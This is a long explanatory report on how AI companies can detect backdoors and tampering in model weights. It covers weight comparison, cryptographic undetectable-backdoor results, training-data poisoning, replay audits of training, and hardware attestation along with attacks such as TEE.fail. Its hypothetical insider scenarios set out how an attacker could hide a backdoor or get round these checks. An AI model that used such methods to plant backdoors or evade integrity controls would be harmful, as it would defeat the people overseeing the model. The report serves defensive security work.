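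How the approver measures the change makes a big difference. Take a model with 400,000 neurons, and suppose fine-tuning moves each neuron's weights by 1% of their overall size. Somebody then replaces ten neurons completely, a change of 100% each. The usual way to measure the total distance is to square the changes, add them up and take the square root:

- Fine-tuning alone: √(400,000 × 0.01²) = √40 ≈ 6.3
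- With ten replaced neurons: √(40 + 10 × 1²) = √50 ≈ 7.1

An approver who looked only at the total change would see a rise of about 12% and might attribute it to a slightly longer training run. If the software instead ranked the neurons by how much each had changed, the ten neurons would be at the top of the list, each with 100 times the typical change.

The ranking works because the edit is concentrated. Kirkwood's objection applies here too, because an attacker who expects this comparison will try to make the edit look like fine-tuning. BadEngram already changed far more weights than Lazarus did, though only in six of the model's named blocks of numbers. The comparison would expose the attack at once if Tom had declared no change to those blocks, but an approver would find the attack much harder to detect if he had declared that he was retraining exactly those blocks, because the approver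 would expect them to change.

The comparison also depends on having the right original. If Tom can edit the stored copy of the previous release, he can put the same backdoor in both versions, and subtracting one from the other won't reveal it. The approver's software should therefore check the old copy against its signed manifest and the log before using it. The company also has to keep the full weights, because a digest can show that a file changed but not which neurons did. Somebody other than Tom must control the software that reports the result, or he could show the approvers a false one.

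Even a genuine copy of the previous release may contain a backdoor. Subtracting its weights from the new ones shows only what has changed since the company approved that release, so the evidence can be no more reliable than that earlier approval. The company trained the first model in the series from scratch, so there was no earlier model to compare it with.

### Whether direct edits are a lesser worry

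Lazarus seems to contradict Banerjee and Aarne, who rank direct edits to weights below poisoned training data because edits leave "clear forensic signatures". Their examples, zeroed weights and random noise, do leave such signatures. Noise, for instance, shows up in the validation loss, the model's average error on text it hasn't trained on, which developers record with each checkpoint during training.

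A Lazarus edit would probably have almost no effect on the average loss. If the trigger appears in one passage in a million, and the loss on that passage rises by 10, an enormous increase, the average would rise by only 0.00001, which is too little to notice on a chart.

Both sides depend on a preserved reference, so they agree more than this suggests. Banerjee and Aarne rely on logged checkpoints, and they recommend checksums and signatures against an attacker who swaps the whole model. The same checksums would catch a Lazarus edit to a signed checkpoint. Fogel and colleagues confirmed this for their own attack by building a program that checks a model against its publisher's signed manifest before loading it. The program accepted the original Qwen checkpoint and rejected the altered one.

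Banerjee and Aarne seem right that direct edits are less of a worry once a company has signed a checkpoint and makes its servers verify it. They are too optimistic about edits made before signing. If Tom alters ten neurons and a legitimate round of fine-tuning then starts from the altered file, every weight may change. A comparison with last month's release will then show his edit mixed with everyone else's changes. To find his edit, the company would need to compare the file that fine-tuning started from with a trusted copy from just before he made it.

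### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

There are limits to how well any scanner can check a model that has no predecessor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of their application so that the model always approves it.

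Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to reverse the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a practical amount of time (formally, time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size) can tell the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They prove two main results, which differ in what the tester can see.

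If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature on the rest, and changes its answer if so. Without the private key, a tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which is infeasible. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help, because each signature is valid for only one input. Somebody who inspected the weights might still notice the signature checker, since the construction doesn't hide it.

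The other result is more striking, because the tester can see all the weights and the training data. It covers much simpler models, with one hidden layer, that calculate

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Here x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training chooses only the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws the gᵢ from a rigged source. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the sum had three terms, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, the total would go from 0.6 to −0.6, and an approved loan would become a rejected one.

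To anyone without the key, the numbers look random. The proof shows that telling them from honestly generated ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. If those problems turn out to be easy, the guarantee fails. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different assumption, for another simple type of network. In both cases the attacker tampers only with the randomness, so even proof that the company used the right data and code would not reveal the backdoor. As a defence, they suggest that someone else supply the random numbers.

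The theorem about visible weights doesn't cover large language models, because its proof needs the rigged numbers to stay as the attacker left them, and training adjusts all of a language model's many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also write that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is too broad if it means every backdoor, since they proved only that someone can make an undetectable one. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its own tests.

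The theorem also doesn't rule out detecting a backdoored replacement by comparing its weights with a trusted copy. The tester in the second result has no such copy, and must tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. If Tom replaced an approved classifier with a backdoored one, its digest would no longer match the approved digest, however well he had hidden the key. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution when approving newly trained models, but it casts little doubt on checks that an old one hasn't changed.

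Briefly retraining the model before release isn't a dependable remedy either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rewritten so that the standard training method leaves all its weights unchanged. An approver could notice that the weights hadn't changed, but Microsoft cites experiments by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models.

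### Later work on the theorem

Some later work made the problem look worse. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a cryptographic backdoor directly into a model's weights. It also cites a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues, who obtained backdoors with no possible defence when the attacker can choose the model's function directly.

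Kaneko's own result is more encouraging, but it applies to poisoned training data. Suppose an attacker labels 500 examples according to a secret rule about which inputs are triggers, and training on them produces a working backdoor. A defender with 500 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training to get a model that detects the same triggers. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because then the attacker's own training wouldn't install it.

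Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This result is of limited use to a release approver because the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a company might collect after an attack but is unlikely to have on the day of release. Kaneko also distinguishes working out the rule from noticing that a backdoor exists, and his result covers only working out the rule. It excludes backdoors created by direct edits or rigged randomness, and an insider with write access could use either.

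### Which releases an approver can judge

An approver can judge a release best when nothing about the model is supposed to change, as when the company moves it to a new data centre or returns to an earlier release, because comparing digests shows whether the weights are the same.

Converting a model to a more compact number format changes every file, but an approver can still check the conversion closely. If the conversion always gives the same result, another team can repeat it from the signed original and compare digests. Otherwise, software can check the rounding. If the compact format keeps only multiples of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 should become 0.12, and no weight should move by more than 0.005. This would let Maria confirm that nobody made a larger change during the conversion. She would still want the evaluators to test the compact version, since rounding alone can change some answers.

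A small, declared change is the next easiest to check. If Tom says he retrained only the last two layers to improve the model's Spanish, Sentry's layer digests can confirm that he left the others alone. The approver can then rank the changed neurons in those two layers, look into any that stand out, and test whether the Spanish improved and whether anything else got worse. The layers could still contain a backdoor, since BadEngram fitted one into less than 0.02% of a model's weights. A company can make its approvers' work easier by keeping each change small and submitting changes one at a time.

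An approver can tell much less about a full retraining, which is how a company usually makes its most important new models. Two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights throughout, even with the same data, so subtracting one model from the other gives no useful list of suspicious neurons. The approver has test results that may miss a hidden trigger, and perhaps a scan with an unknown error rate. Any stronger evidence would have to come from the record of how the company trained the model.

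When Maria approves such a release, she can truthfully say that these are the files the evaluators tested and that the files passed the listed tests, but not that the model has no backdoor.

Because an approver can't be sure what new weights do, Microsoft also recommends limiting what an agent can do if its model is compromised. It advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic and having a person approve risky actions. In the Nemotron test, the altered model's command to download a script would have failed on a machine that couldn't reach the attacker's server.

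## Records of training and attempts to replay it

A signature on a finished model can't show whether someone corrupted the model during training. If Tom slips poisoned examples into the training data in March and Maria signs the finished model in June, every server will accept it, so evidence of the tampering has to come from the training itself.

Outsiders can also poison training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

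### The ByteDance case

ByteDance accuses its former intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with training code. Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that the company dismissed him in August 2024 and made the accusation in an internal memo that November. A Beijing court accepted its lawsuit, which demanded US$1.1m and a public apology. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*, the company said rumours that the affair involved more than 8,000 GPUs were "seriously exaggerated".

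The court found that Tian had broken his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance sought, and to forfeit all his wages, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report from October 2026. ByteDance has appealed, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) gives conflicting accounts from Tian and his former colleagues of what he did. Tian says he used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times over ten days, because that intern had been stopping other people's. He denies poisoning anything. Five people, including researchers on two of the affected projects, allege that he interfered from March to July 2024. They say he altered how models trained while the logs looked normal, and made the data order unrepeatable so that nobody could reproduce the faults.

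凤凰网科技 checked the identities of some of these witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on one of the projects. They were well placed to know what happened, but neither that nor a finding of breach of contract proves their account. If their account is true, ordinary training logs would not have been enough to expose the tampering.

### Signed statements about training

A company can sign a statement of how it trained a model, as well as signing the model itself. CoSAI calls this statement a provenance claim, in which a named party attests that a model came from a certain process with certain inputs. The in-toto format, which OMS already uses for manifests, can carry the claim alongside the digest of the finished model.

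Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that the statement for a training run should cover:

- the datasets, their digests and how the run sampled from them
- the training scripts and their exact version
- the software environment
- settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size and the random seeds
- the type of chip and its driver software
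- start and end times, a digest of the training logs and the digests of the output files.

A company that fine-tunes models should also record the parent checkpoint's digest, which this list doesn't name separately. Otherwise Tom could start from a backdoored copy of the parent and still describe the data and code truthfully.

Who writes the statement matters as much as what it contains. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework for software builds, grades companies partly on who produces the build record. At its first build level, a record exists. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At the third, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the code it runs. If Tom writes the statement himself, he can list the clean dataset and train on another one. A training service that hashes the data while reading it would make this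 much harder, as long as Tom can't change the service and his code can't fetch extra data.

Tan and colleagues say that SLSA, which was designed for software, largely overlooks where a model's data came from and how the model changes over time. Spoczynski and Melara say there is still no efficient way to cryptographically bind statements about training data to the resulting model. A signed statement can list the digests of a dataset and a model together, but the signature doesn't show that training on the dataset produced the model.

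### A gate for models without records

Signed statements are of little use if a company releases models without them. Tan and colleagues therefore propose a "promotion gate", a program that checks models before they enter a trusted environment such as training or deployment. The gate checks the model's file format and blocks unsafe ways of loading it. It verifies any signatures and in-toto statements, then scans the files and software packages for malicious code. It can also use reports from security tools that have run the model in isolation. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons.

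In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no identified signer and uses an unsafe format like pickle. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and reports what is missing to the team. If the checkpoint tries to contact an outside server during an isolated test, the gate blocks the checkpoint.

The four-page paper does not measure how well this works. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks trigger at least one rule, how long the checks take and how often the gate stops harmless models. They acknowledge that the gate may miss subtle backdoors.

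The gate is meant mainly for models and software from outside, which often lack signed records, so it quarantines anything without one. An AI company could be stricter with its own models and block any that lack a complete record. This would stop Tom from releasing a checkpoint he had made on an unrecorded machine, though not from releasing one whose record was complete but false.

### Rerunning part of the training

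The most direct way to test a training record is to repeat the training. Repeating a whole run is usually too expensive, and a rerun with different random numbers wouldn't produce the same weights. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that a short stretch is easier to check. If a verifier starts from the same saved state and uses the same data in the same order, a few steps should almost exactly reproduce the original result.

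Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, turn this into an audit for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The same procedure would suit a security team checking Tom's work:

1. Before training, the two sides fix the code, settings, starting weights and dataset, and record their digests.
2. During training, the software records a digest for every step and saves the complete state at regular intervals. This includes the weights, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data.
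3. After training, the trainer seals the record so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
4. Only then does the verifier choose which steps to check, at random.
5. For each chosen step, the verifier loads the last saved state before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results with the record.

If Tom knew in advance which steps the verifier would choose, he could run those honestly and corrupt others.

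Xia and colleagues tested this on a model with seven billion weights, which they fine-tuned for 100 steps. They planted three faults, one of which was a false record that the weights had not moved at step 35. The replay showed a movement of about 0.085, so the verifier rejected the run. The random audit stopped there, and they used separate, targeted checks to confirm that the verifier would also reject the other two. The false record resembles the allegation at ByteDance that the logs looked normal while the training was not.

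The verifier spent 145 seconds replaying 34 steps before it found the fault, about 40% of the 363 seconds that training took. Some of those steps were repeats, because the verifier had to go back to the last saved state for each check.

### The chance of catching one corrupted segment

A verifier who replays only part of a run may miss the corrupted part. Suppose the run consists of equal segments and a fraction f of them are corrupt. A segment chosen at random is honest with probability 1 − f. If the verifier makes k independent choices, the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one corrupted segment is

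1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

A run of 81,000 steps, saved every 100 steps, has 810 segments. The table shows how much the result depends on how many of them are corrupt:

| Share of segments that are corrupt | 10 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| One segment in 810 | 1.2% | 12% |

If Tom corrupts just one of the 810 segments, a verifier who makes 100 checks has only a 12% chance of catching him. A verifier who never checks the same segment twice does slightly better, because the chance of catching Tom is then equal to the share of the run replayed. A 95% chance would still require replaying 770 segments.

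Replay tests each segment from its own starting point. If Tom corrupts segment 300, segment 301 starts from the corrupted weights and trains correctly from there, so it passes the check. The backdoor may survive to the end of training, but only segment 300 fails, and the other 809 segments show no sign of the change.

Sampling therefore works much better against a contractor who skips steps to save money than against one who inserts a backdoor. Skipping one step in 810 saves almost nothing, so the first contractor would have to skip many, while a backdoor may need very little training. The 250 documents that were enough to create one in Anthropic's experiments could fit into one step of a modest training run, although a model might not learn the backdoor from seeing them all at once.

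Xia and colleagues try to raise the chance of catching a bad step by checking suspicious steps more often. Their software ranks steps by how sharply the model's error changed and how far the weights moved, then makes most of its checks in the top 15%. In tests with the seven-billion-weight model over 200 steps, this group contained 9 of 15 steps in which they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, when they set the number of checks to give a 90% chance of picking a bad step, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two learning-rate attacks but raised it by 38% for skipped updates.

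They could choose those numbers of checks only because they knew where the bad steps were, which a real verifier wouldn't know. They also didn't test whether the ranking would pick out steps that used poisoned examples. An insider who knew the ranking rule would try to make those steps look ordinary, so a verifier should still choose some steps at random.

### Why different chips give different weights

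Replaying a training run exactly is hard because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and they split long sums among thousands of small processors. Different chips combine the parts in different orders, so their totals can differ.

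*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's normally keep them. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Each difference is tiny, but thousands of training steps can magnify it.

A verifier could accept small differences, but an attacker can exploit that tolerance. Suppose the verifier accepts any segment in which every weight ends within 0.001 of its recorded value. The attacker could raise one weight by 0.001 in each of 810 segments. If later training didn't undo these increases, the weight would rise by 0.81 in total, which is about 40 times its starting size in a model whose weights typically start at about 0.02.

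The alternative is to make replay exact, so that any difference counts as a failure. There are three main ways to do this.

The simplest way to replay training exactly is to use the same type of chip and the same software for training and checking, with settings that force a fixed order of operations. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps this way on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. With their recording system included, training the 7-billion-weight model took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the training texts.

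The second method makes different chips round numbers the same way. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote software that does every sum in the same order on Nvidia and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors. They used it to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An auditor can repeat any step on a single machine. Running on all 48 of their GPUs, the software was about five times slower than a standard, well-optimized version, not counting the time needed to hash the model's state at each step. The run took 27.8 days, whereas it would have taken about four at the speed they measured for the standard version.

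The third method, which Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024, records how the trainer rounds. The trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds. When a number falls close to the midpoint between two possible results, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the verifier copies that choice. The verifier should copy it only when its own number is also close to the midpoint, because otherwise a dishonest trainer could use the record to move weights further.

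An AI company can use the first method to check its own insiders, because it already owns the right chips. The 13% to 50% slowdown would still be expensive for its largest runs, but the company might accept it for fine-tuning, which takes much less computing. The method with the fivefold slowdown makes more sense for a public model that outsiders want to check on their own machines.

### The cost of keeping every step

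OPEN-1B's training software stores each weight in two bytes and keeps two running averages for it, at four bytes each. A saved state therefore takes ten bytes per weight, or about 16 GB for the whole model. The run had 80,957 steps, so saving the state at every step would take about 1,300 terabytes. Donaghy and colleagues instead published a checkpoint every 100 steps.

| Model | One saved state | Every step | Every 100th step |
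|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OPEN-1B, 1.61 billion weights | 16 GB | 1.3 PB | 13 TB |
| A model with 200 billion weights and as many steps | 2 TB | 162 PB | 1.6 PB |

Digests take far less storage than the full training state. At 32 bytes each, the digests for every step of OPEN-1B take 2.6 MB. A company can therefore keep a digest for every step and save the full state only occasionally. A verifier who replays a segment can use the digests to find the first step where the replay differs from the record.

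Saving fewer states makes each check slower. A segment of 100 steps took OPEN-1B's 48 GPUs about 47 minutes, so a verifier with one such GPU would need roughly a day and a half to replay it. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps until they have covered the whole run. This could work for an open model that interests enough people, but a company with secret weights would have to check the whole run itself or pay trusted auditors.

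### Proof-of-learning and Shavit's proposal

The best-known early version of this idea is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. It was meant to let a model's owner prove that they had trained the model and not stolen it. The owner saves intermediate states during training, and a verifier reruns the segments in which the weights changed most, allowing for small differences in the results.

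Both choices turned out to be weaknesses. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues showed how to forge such a proof with less work than honest training. "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think", by Fang and colleagues, described further attacks in 2023. Xia and colleagues cite that paper as their reason for insisting on exact matches. An attacker can also evade a verifier who checks only the largest changes by making small ones.

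Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed replay as a way for governments to check whether developers are following rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a digest of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and rerun parts of the recorded training to check whether it could have produced the digests. They would also need to keep track of who owned the chips.

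The proposal has a clear advantage against an insider because the digests come from the chips, not from records Tom can edit. But Shavit designed it to find runs that use huge amounts of computing power, and occasional snapshots could easily miss a brief change.

Shavit later worked with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud on ways to test whether a developer had trained a model on the data it declared. Donaghy and colleagues object that such tests give only probable answers and could miss a backdoor, since a few training examples are enough to create one.

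### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the verifier to see the weights and the data, which a company may not want to show outsiders. A zero-knowledge proof that the company followed the declared procedure would keep both secret, but it would take a lot of computation.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgul, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by proving only the training of an adapter. The software needed about 17 seconds to prove one step for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one twice the size. At 17 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two days. The final proof is about 4 MB, and a laptop can verify it in roughly 0.2 seconds. The proof covers every step, so Tom couldn't count on the verifier missing the corrupted one.

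*zkLLMPoT* (Liang et al., 2026) can handle much larger models because its certificate covers only the outcome of training, so the computation required doesn't grow with the number of training steps. Liang and colleagues evaluated it on models about 100 times the size of the largest in the earlier systems they compare. However, a certificate that a model performs well doesn't show how the model was trained, so a backdoored model that performed equally well could presumably earn the same certificate.

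Replay seems the better choice inside a company, since the security team can usually get permission to see the data. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful for convincing regulators or customers, but nobody has yet shown that they can cover every step of training a frontier model.

### Poison in the approved data

All these methods test whether the company followed its declared procedure. If Tom adds his examples before the company records the dataset's digest, they become part of that procedure. An exact replay will then reproduce his backdoor, and a zero-knowledge proof will correctly confirm that the model came from the poisoned data. Xia and colleagues explicitly say that their audit can't catch this attack.

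*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a record of training by trial and error in a simulated environment. A verifier can use the record to repeat each move in the environment and can confirm that nobody has altered the record. According to the paper, passing these checks doesn't prove that the claimed training procedure produced the record.

The company therefore has to examine the data before it fixes the digest. Whoever approves the data faces the same problem as the approver of new weights, on a larger scale. If 250 of the 332 million documents in OPEN-1B's dataset were poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 chosen at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing one.

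A good record is more useful once someone has found the backdoor. CoSAI notes that auditors can use provenance claims to trace a faulty model back to a compromised source. OPEN-1B's software fixes the order of the data in advance, so an investigator could work out exactly which steps used a given document. If Tom's examples first appeared at step 60,000, the company could remove them, restart from the last checkpoint before that step, and avoid repeating almost three-quarters of the training.

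## Hardware attestation of the weights being served

Signatures, log entries and approvals apply to files, but users get their answers from a copy of those files in a GPU's memory. With these measures alone, only the server's own software can report which copy it loaded. An administrator of the server can remove the signature check and make the software report that the check passed. Hardware attestation gives other machines better evidence. A chip in the server signs a statement about the software and data on that machine, using a key that no administrator can read.

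Attestation is part of confidential computing, in which a processor runs software inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On servers, this area is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the server's main operating system from reading it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

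### From a random number to a decryption key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a company can keep a model's weights encrypted until a server has passed attestation. The process has six steps:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, along with rules for releasing it. A separate program, the verifier, receives the reference values for approved firmware and software.
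2. The server starts the virtual machine. As each piece of software loads, the machine computes its digest, known as a measurement.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs its measurements together with the nonce. The GPU signs a report too, with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory and never exposes to software.
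5. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The nonce prevents Tom from reusing an old report. Suppose he saves a valid report on Monday and alters the server on Tuesday. If the verifier sends a new nonce on Tuesday and Tom replies with the saved report, the verifier finds Monday's nonce in it and rejects the report.

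Tom can't erase a measurement either. TDX keeps the later measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. Each new value is H(old value, new measurement), as in a hash chain. If he loads an extra program that the machine measures, he can't return the register to its approved value without restarting the virtual machine.

### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

Protecting only the CPU leaves the weights exposed once the server copies them to a GPU. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA responded by adding a confidential mode to its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100.

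A GPU's attestation report shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but not which computer is sending it work. Intel considers it safer to check both the GPU and the processor than the GPU alone, because the GPU relies on the processor's protected area to control the data that reaches it.

Putting the same nonce in both reports shows that both are recent, but not that the two chips are in the same server. A dishonest operator could forward the nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's report. To rule this out, the approved software in the virtual machine has to open an encrypted connection to its own GPU and check that GPU's report.

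There is no finished standard for presenting the combined result. Kostal and colleagues (2026) propose one for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and revised in July 2026. Under the draft, a key service would release a key only after confirming that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound together.

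Large models are harder to attest because they run on several GPUs. The 400 GB checkpoint needs at least six H100s with 80 GB of memory each, and the verifier has to check every one, since a single unapproved GPU could alter the answers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its software for attested containers list support for single H100 and H200 GPUs, and for several H100s together in a mode called Protected PCIe. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises the same protection for a whole rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips.

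Outsiders can't easily confirm how well this works, because NVIDIA keeps important parts of the design secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of the GPU's confidential mode, calls the mode a major step forward. But it concludes that the mode secures bulk data "but not always the context around it", and that the proprietary components still make it hard to analyze.

### Binding the weights to the report

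Standard attestation measures firmware and code. The code loads the weights later as data, partly because they are so large, a problem that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* also raises. A server can therefore pass attestation while running the wrong weights.

Releasing a key doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the loader, the program that puts the weights into memory, decrypts the approved files when it has the key but also accepts unencrypted files from a certain folder. Tom could put an altered model in that folder, and every measurement would still match because he wouldn't have changed any code.

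The loader must therefore hash the weights itself and put their digest in the signed report. A TDX report has a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill. The loader could fill it with

H(nonce, manifest digest, connection key),

where the connection key is the public key of the encrypted connection that will carry users' questions. The verifier knows the nonce it sent, the digest of the manifest Maria signed and the key of its own connection, so it can compute the same value and compare. Including the connection key stops Tom from showing a verifier the report of an approved server and then connecting users to a different one.

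Spoczynski and Melara's sample code follows this approach, hashing the model and then passing the result to the function that requests Intel's signed report.

The chip's signature covers the loader's measurement and whatever the loader wrote in the field, but it doesn't show that the written value is accurate. A loader could copy the expected digest from the manifest without reading the weights, or it could hash a file and then load a changed version when it reopened the file. In either case, the report would be genuine but contain a false claim. Somebody has to read the loader's code to rule out such faults.

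The loader should also hash everything else in the manifest, including adapters and the chat template, as well as the system prompt. Otherwise, an employee could change a chatbot's instructions, as happened at xAI, and the attestation report would still match.

### What a remote administrator can still do

Suppose Tom has full administrator rights on the server but never enters the building. With NVIDIA's design, nobody has to trust the host operating system, which he controls. He can't read or edit the weights in the virtual machine's memory. If he replaces the files in storage, the loader computes a different digest, and if he edits the loader, its measurement changes and the key service withholds the key. He can still switch the server off, but users would notice.

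Tom may find it easier to leave the approved server alone, load a different model on an ordinary GPU server, and redirect users' questions there. He doesn't need the key to serve a different model, so the key service would never receive a request and no check would fail.

To keep the weights secret, the key service only needs to demand a report before it releases the key. To protect the integrity of the model that users reach, whatever sends their questions must also demand a report and refuse to use a server without one. In a data centre, this job would fall to the gateway that distributes incoming requests. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST guide, call this gateway a "critical security chokepoint". If Tom administers the gateway, he can turn the check off there. Apple avoids this weakness by having users' own devices compare servers with its public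 log.

Attestation constrains other insiders much less:

- Someone who sets the reference values can approve a loader that skips the hash. Every later check will then succeed. In the version of the process for containers, NVIDIA has the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential computing software register these values.
- Someone who approves the loader's code can let a flaw through, or plant one. The virtual machine also contains an operating system, GPU drivers and a serving framework, and a flaw in any of them might let an attacker change the weights.
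- Someone who runs the key service may be able to edit the release rules or copy the key.

A company can reduce these risks by requiring multi-party approval for changes to reference values and release rules, as for changes to the model itself. Attestation still helps considerably. A large service may have many server administrators, and with attestation, none of them can quietly alter the model on an approved machine. Far fewer people need permission to change the list of approved software.

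Companies have so far promoted the technology mainly as a defence against theft and a way to keep customers' data private. In their 2025 white paper on it, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, set out principles for protecting the confidentiality of users' data, the model or both. Anthropic wrote that it "can use" the technology as one component of its security for weights, which doesn't establish that Claude runs this way.

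elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs have different security designs, and that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre that holds them. The same is true of integrity. If a developer uses several kinds of chip and the gateway has to accept one type of server that can't attest its weights, Tom can send the questions there.

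### Attacks by people who can touch the server

A technician who can open the server is in a much stronger position than a remote administrator. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest processor protections from Intel and AMD. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it came weeks after two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap. Those attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5.

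The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot to observe the data passing through. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack also requires control of the server's operating system kernel and takes about three minutes. A technician with administrator rights could do this alone. Tom, with a remote login, could do it with a technician's help but not alone, and a cleaner with a key to the room could not do it alone either.

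Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The attack works because the processor encrypts memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it protected only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect as much as 1 TB.

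Chuang and colleagues used the attack to extract an Intel attestation key from a fully updated server. With that key, they could sign a false report about any software on a machine with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer, then ran programs on their own GPU outside the protected mode. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

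A combined report like the one Kostal and colleagues propose would probably not prevent this. The evidence that the GPU belongs to a particular virtual machine depends on the processor's signature, so an attacker with the processor's key can sign false evidence.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what these products are meant to stop, and according to SC Media neither plans to issue a fix. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

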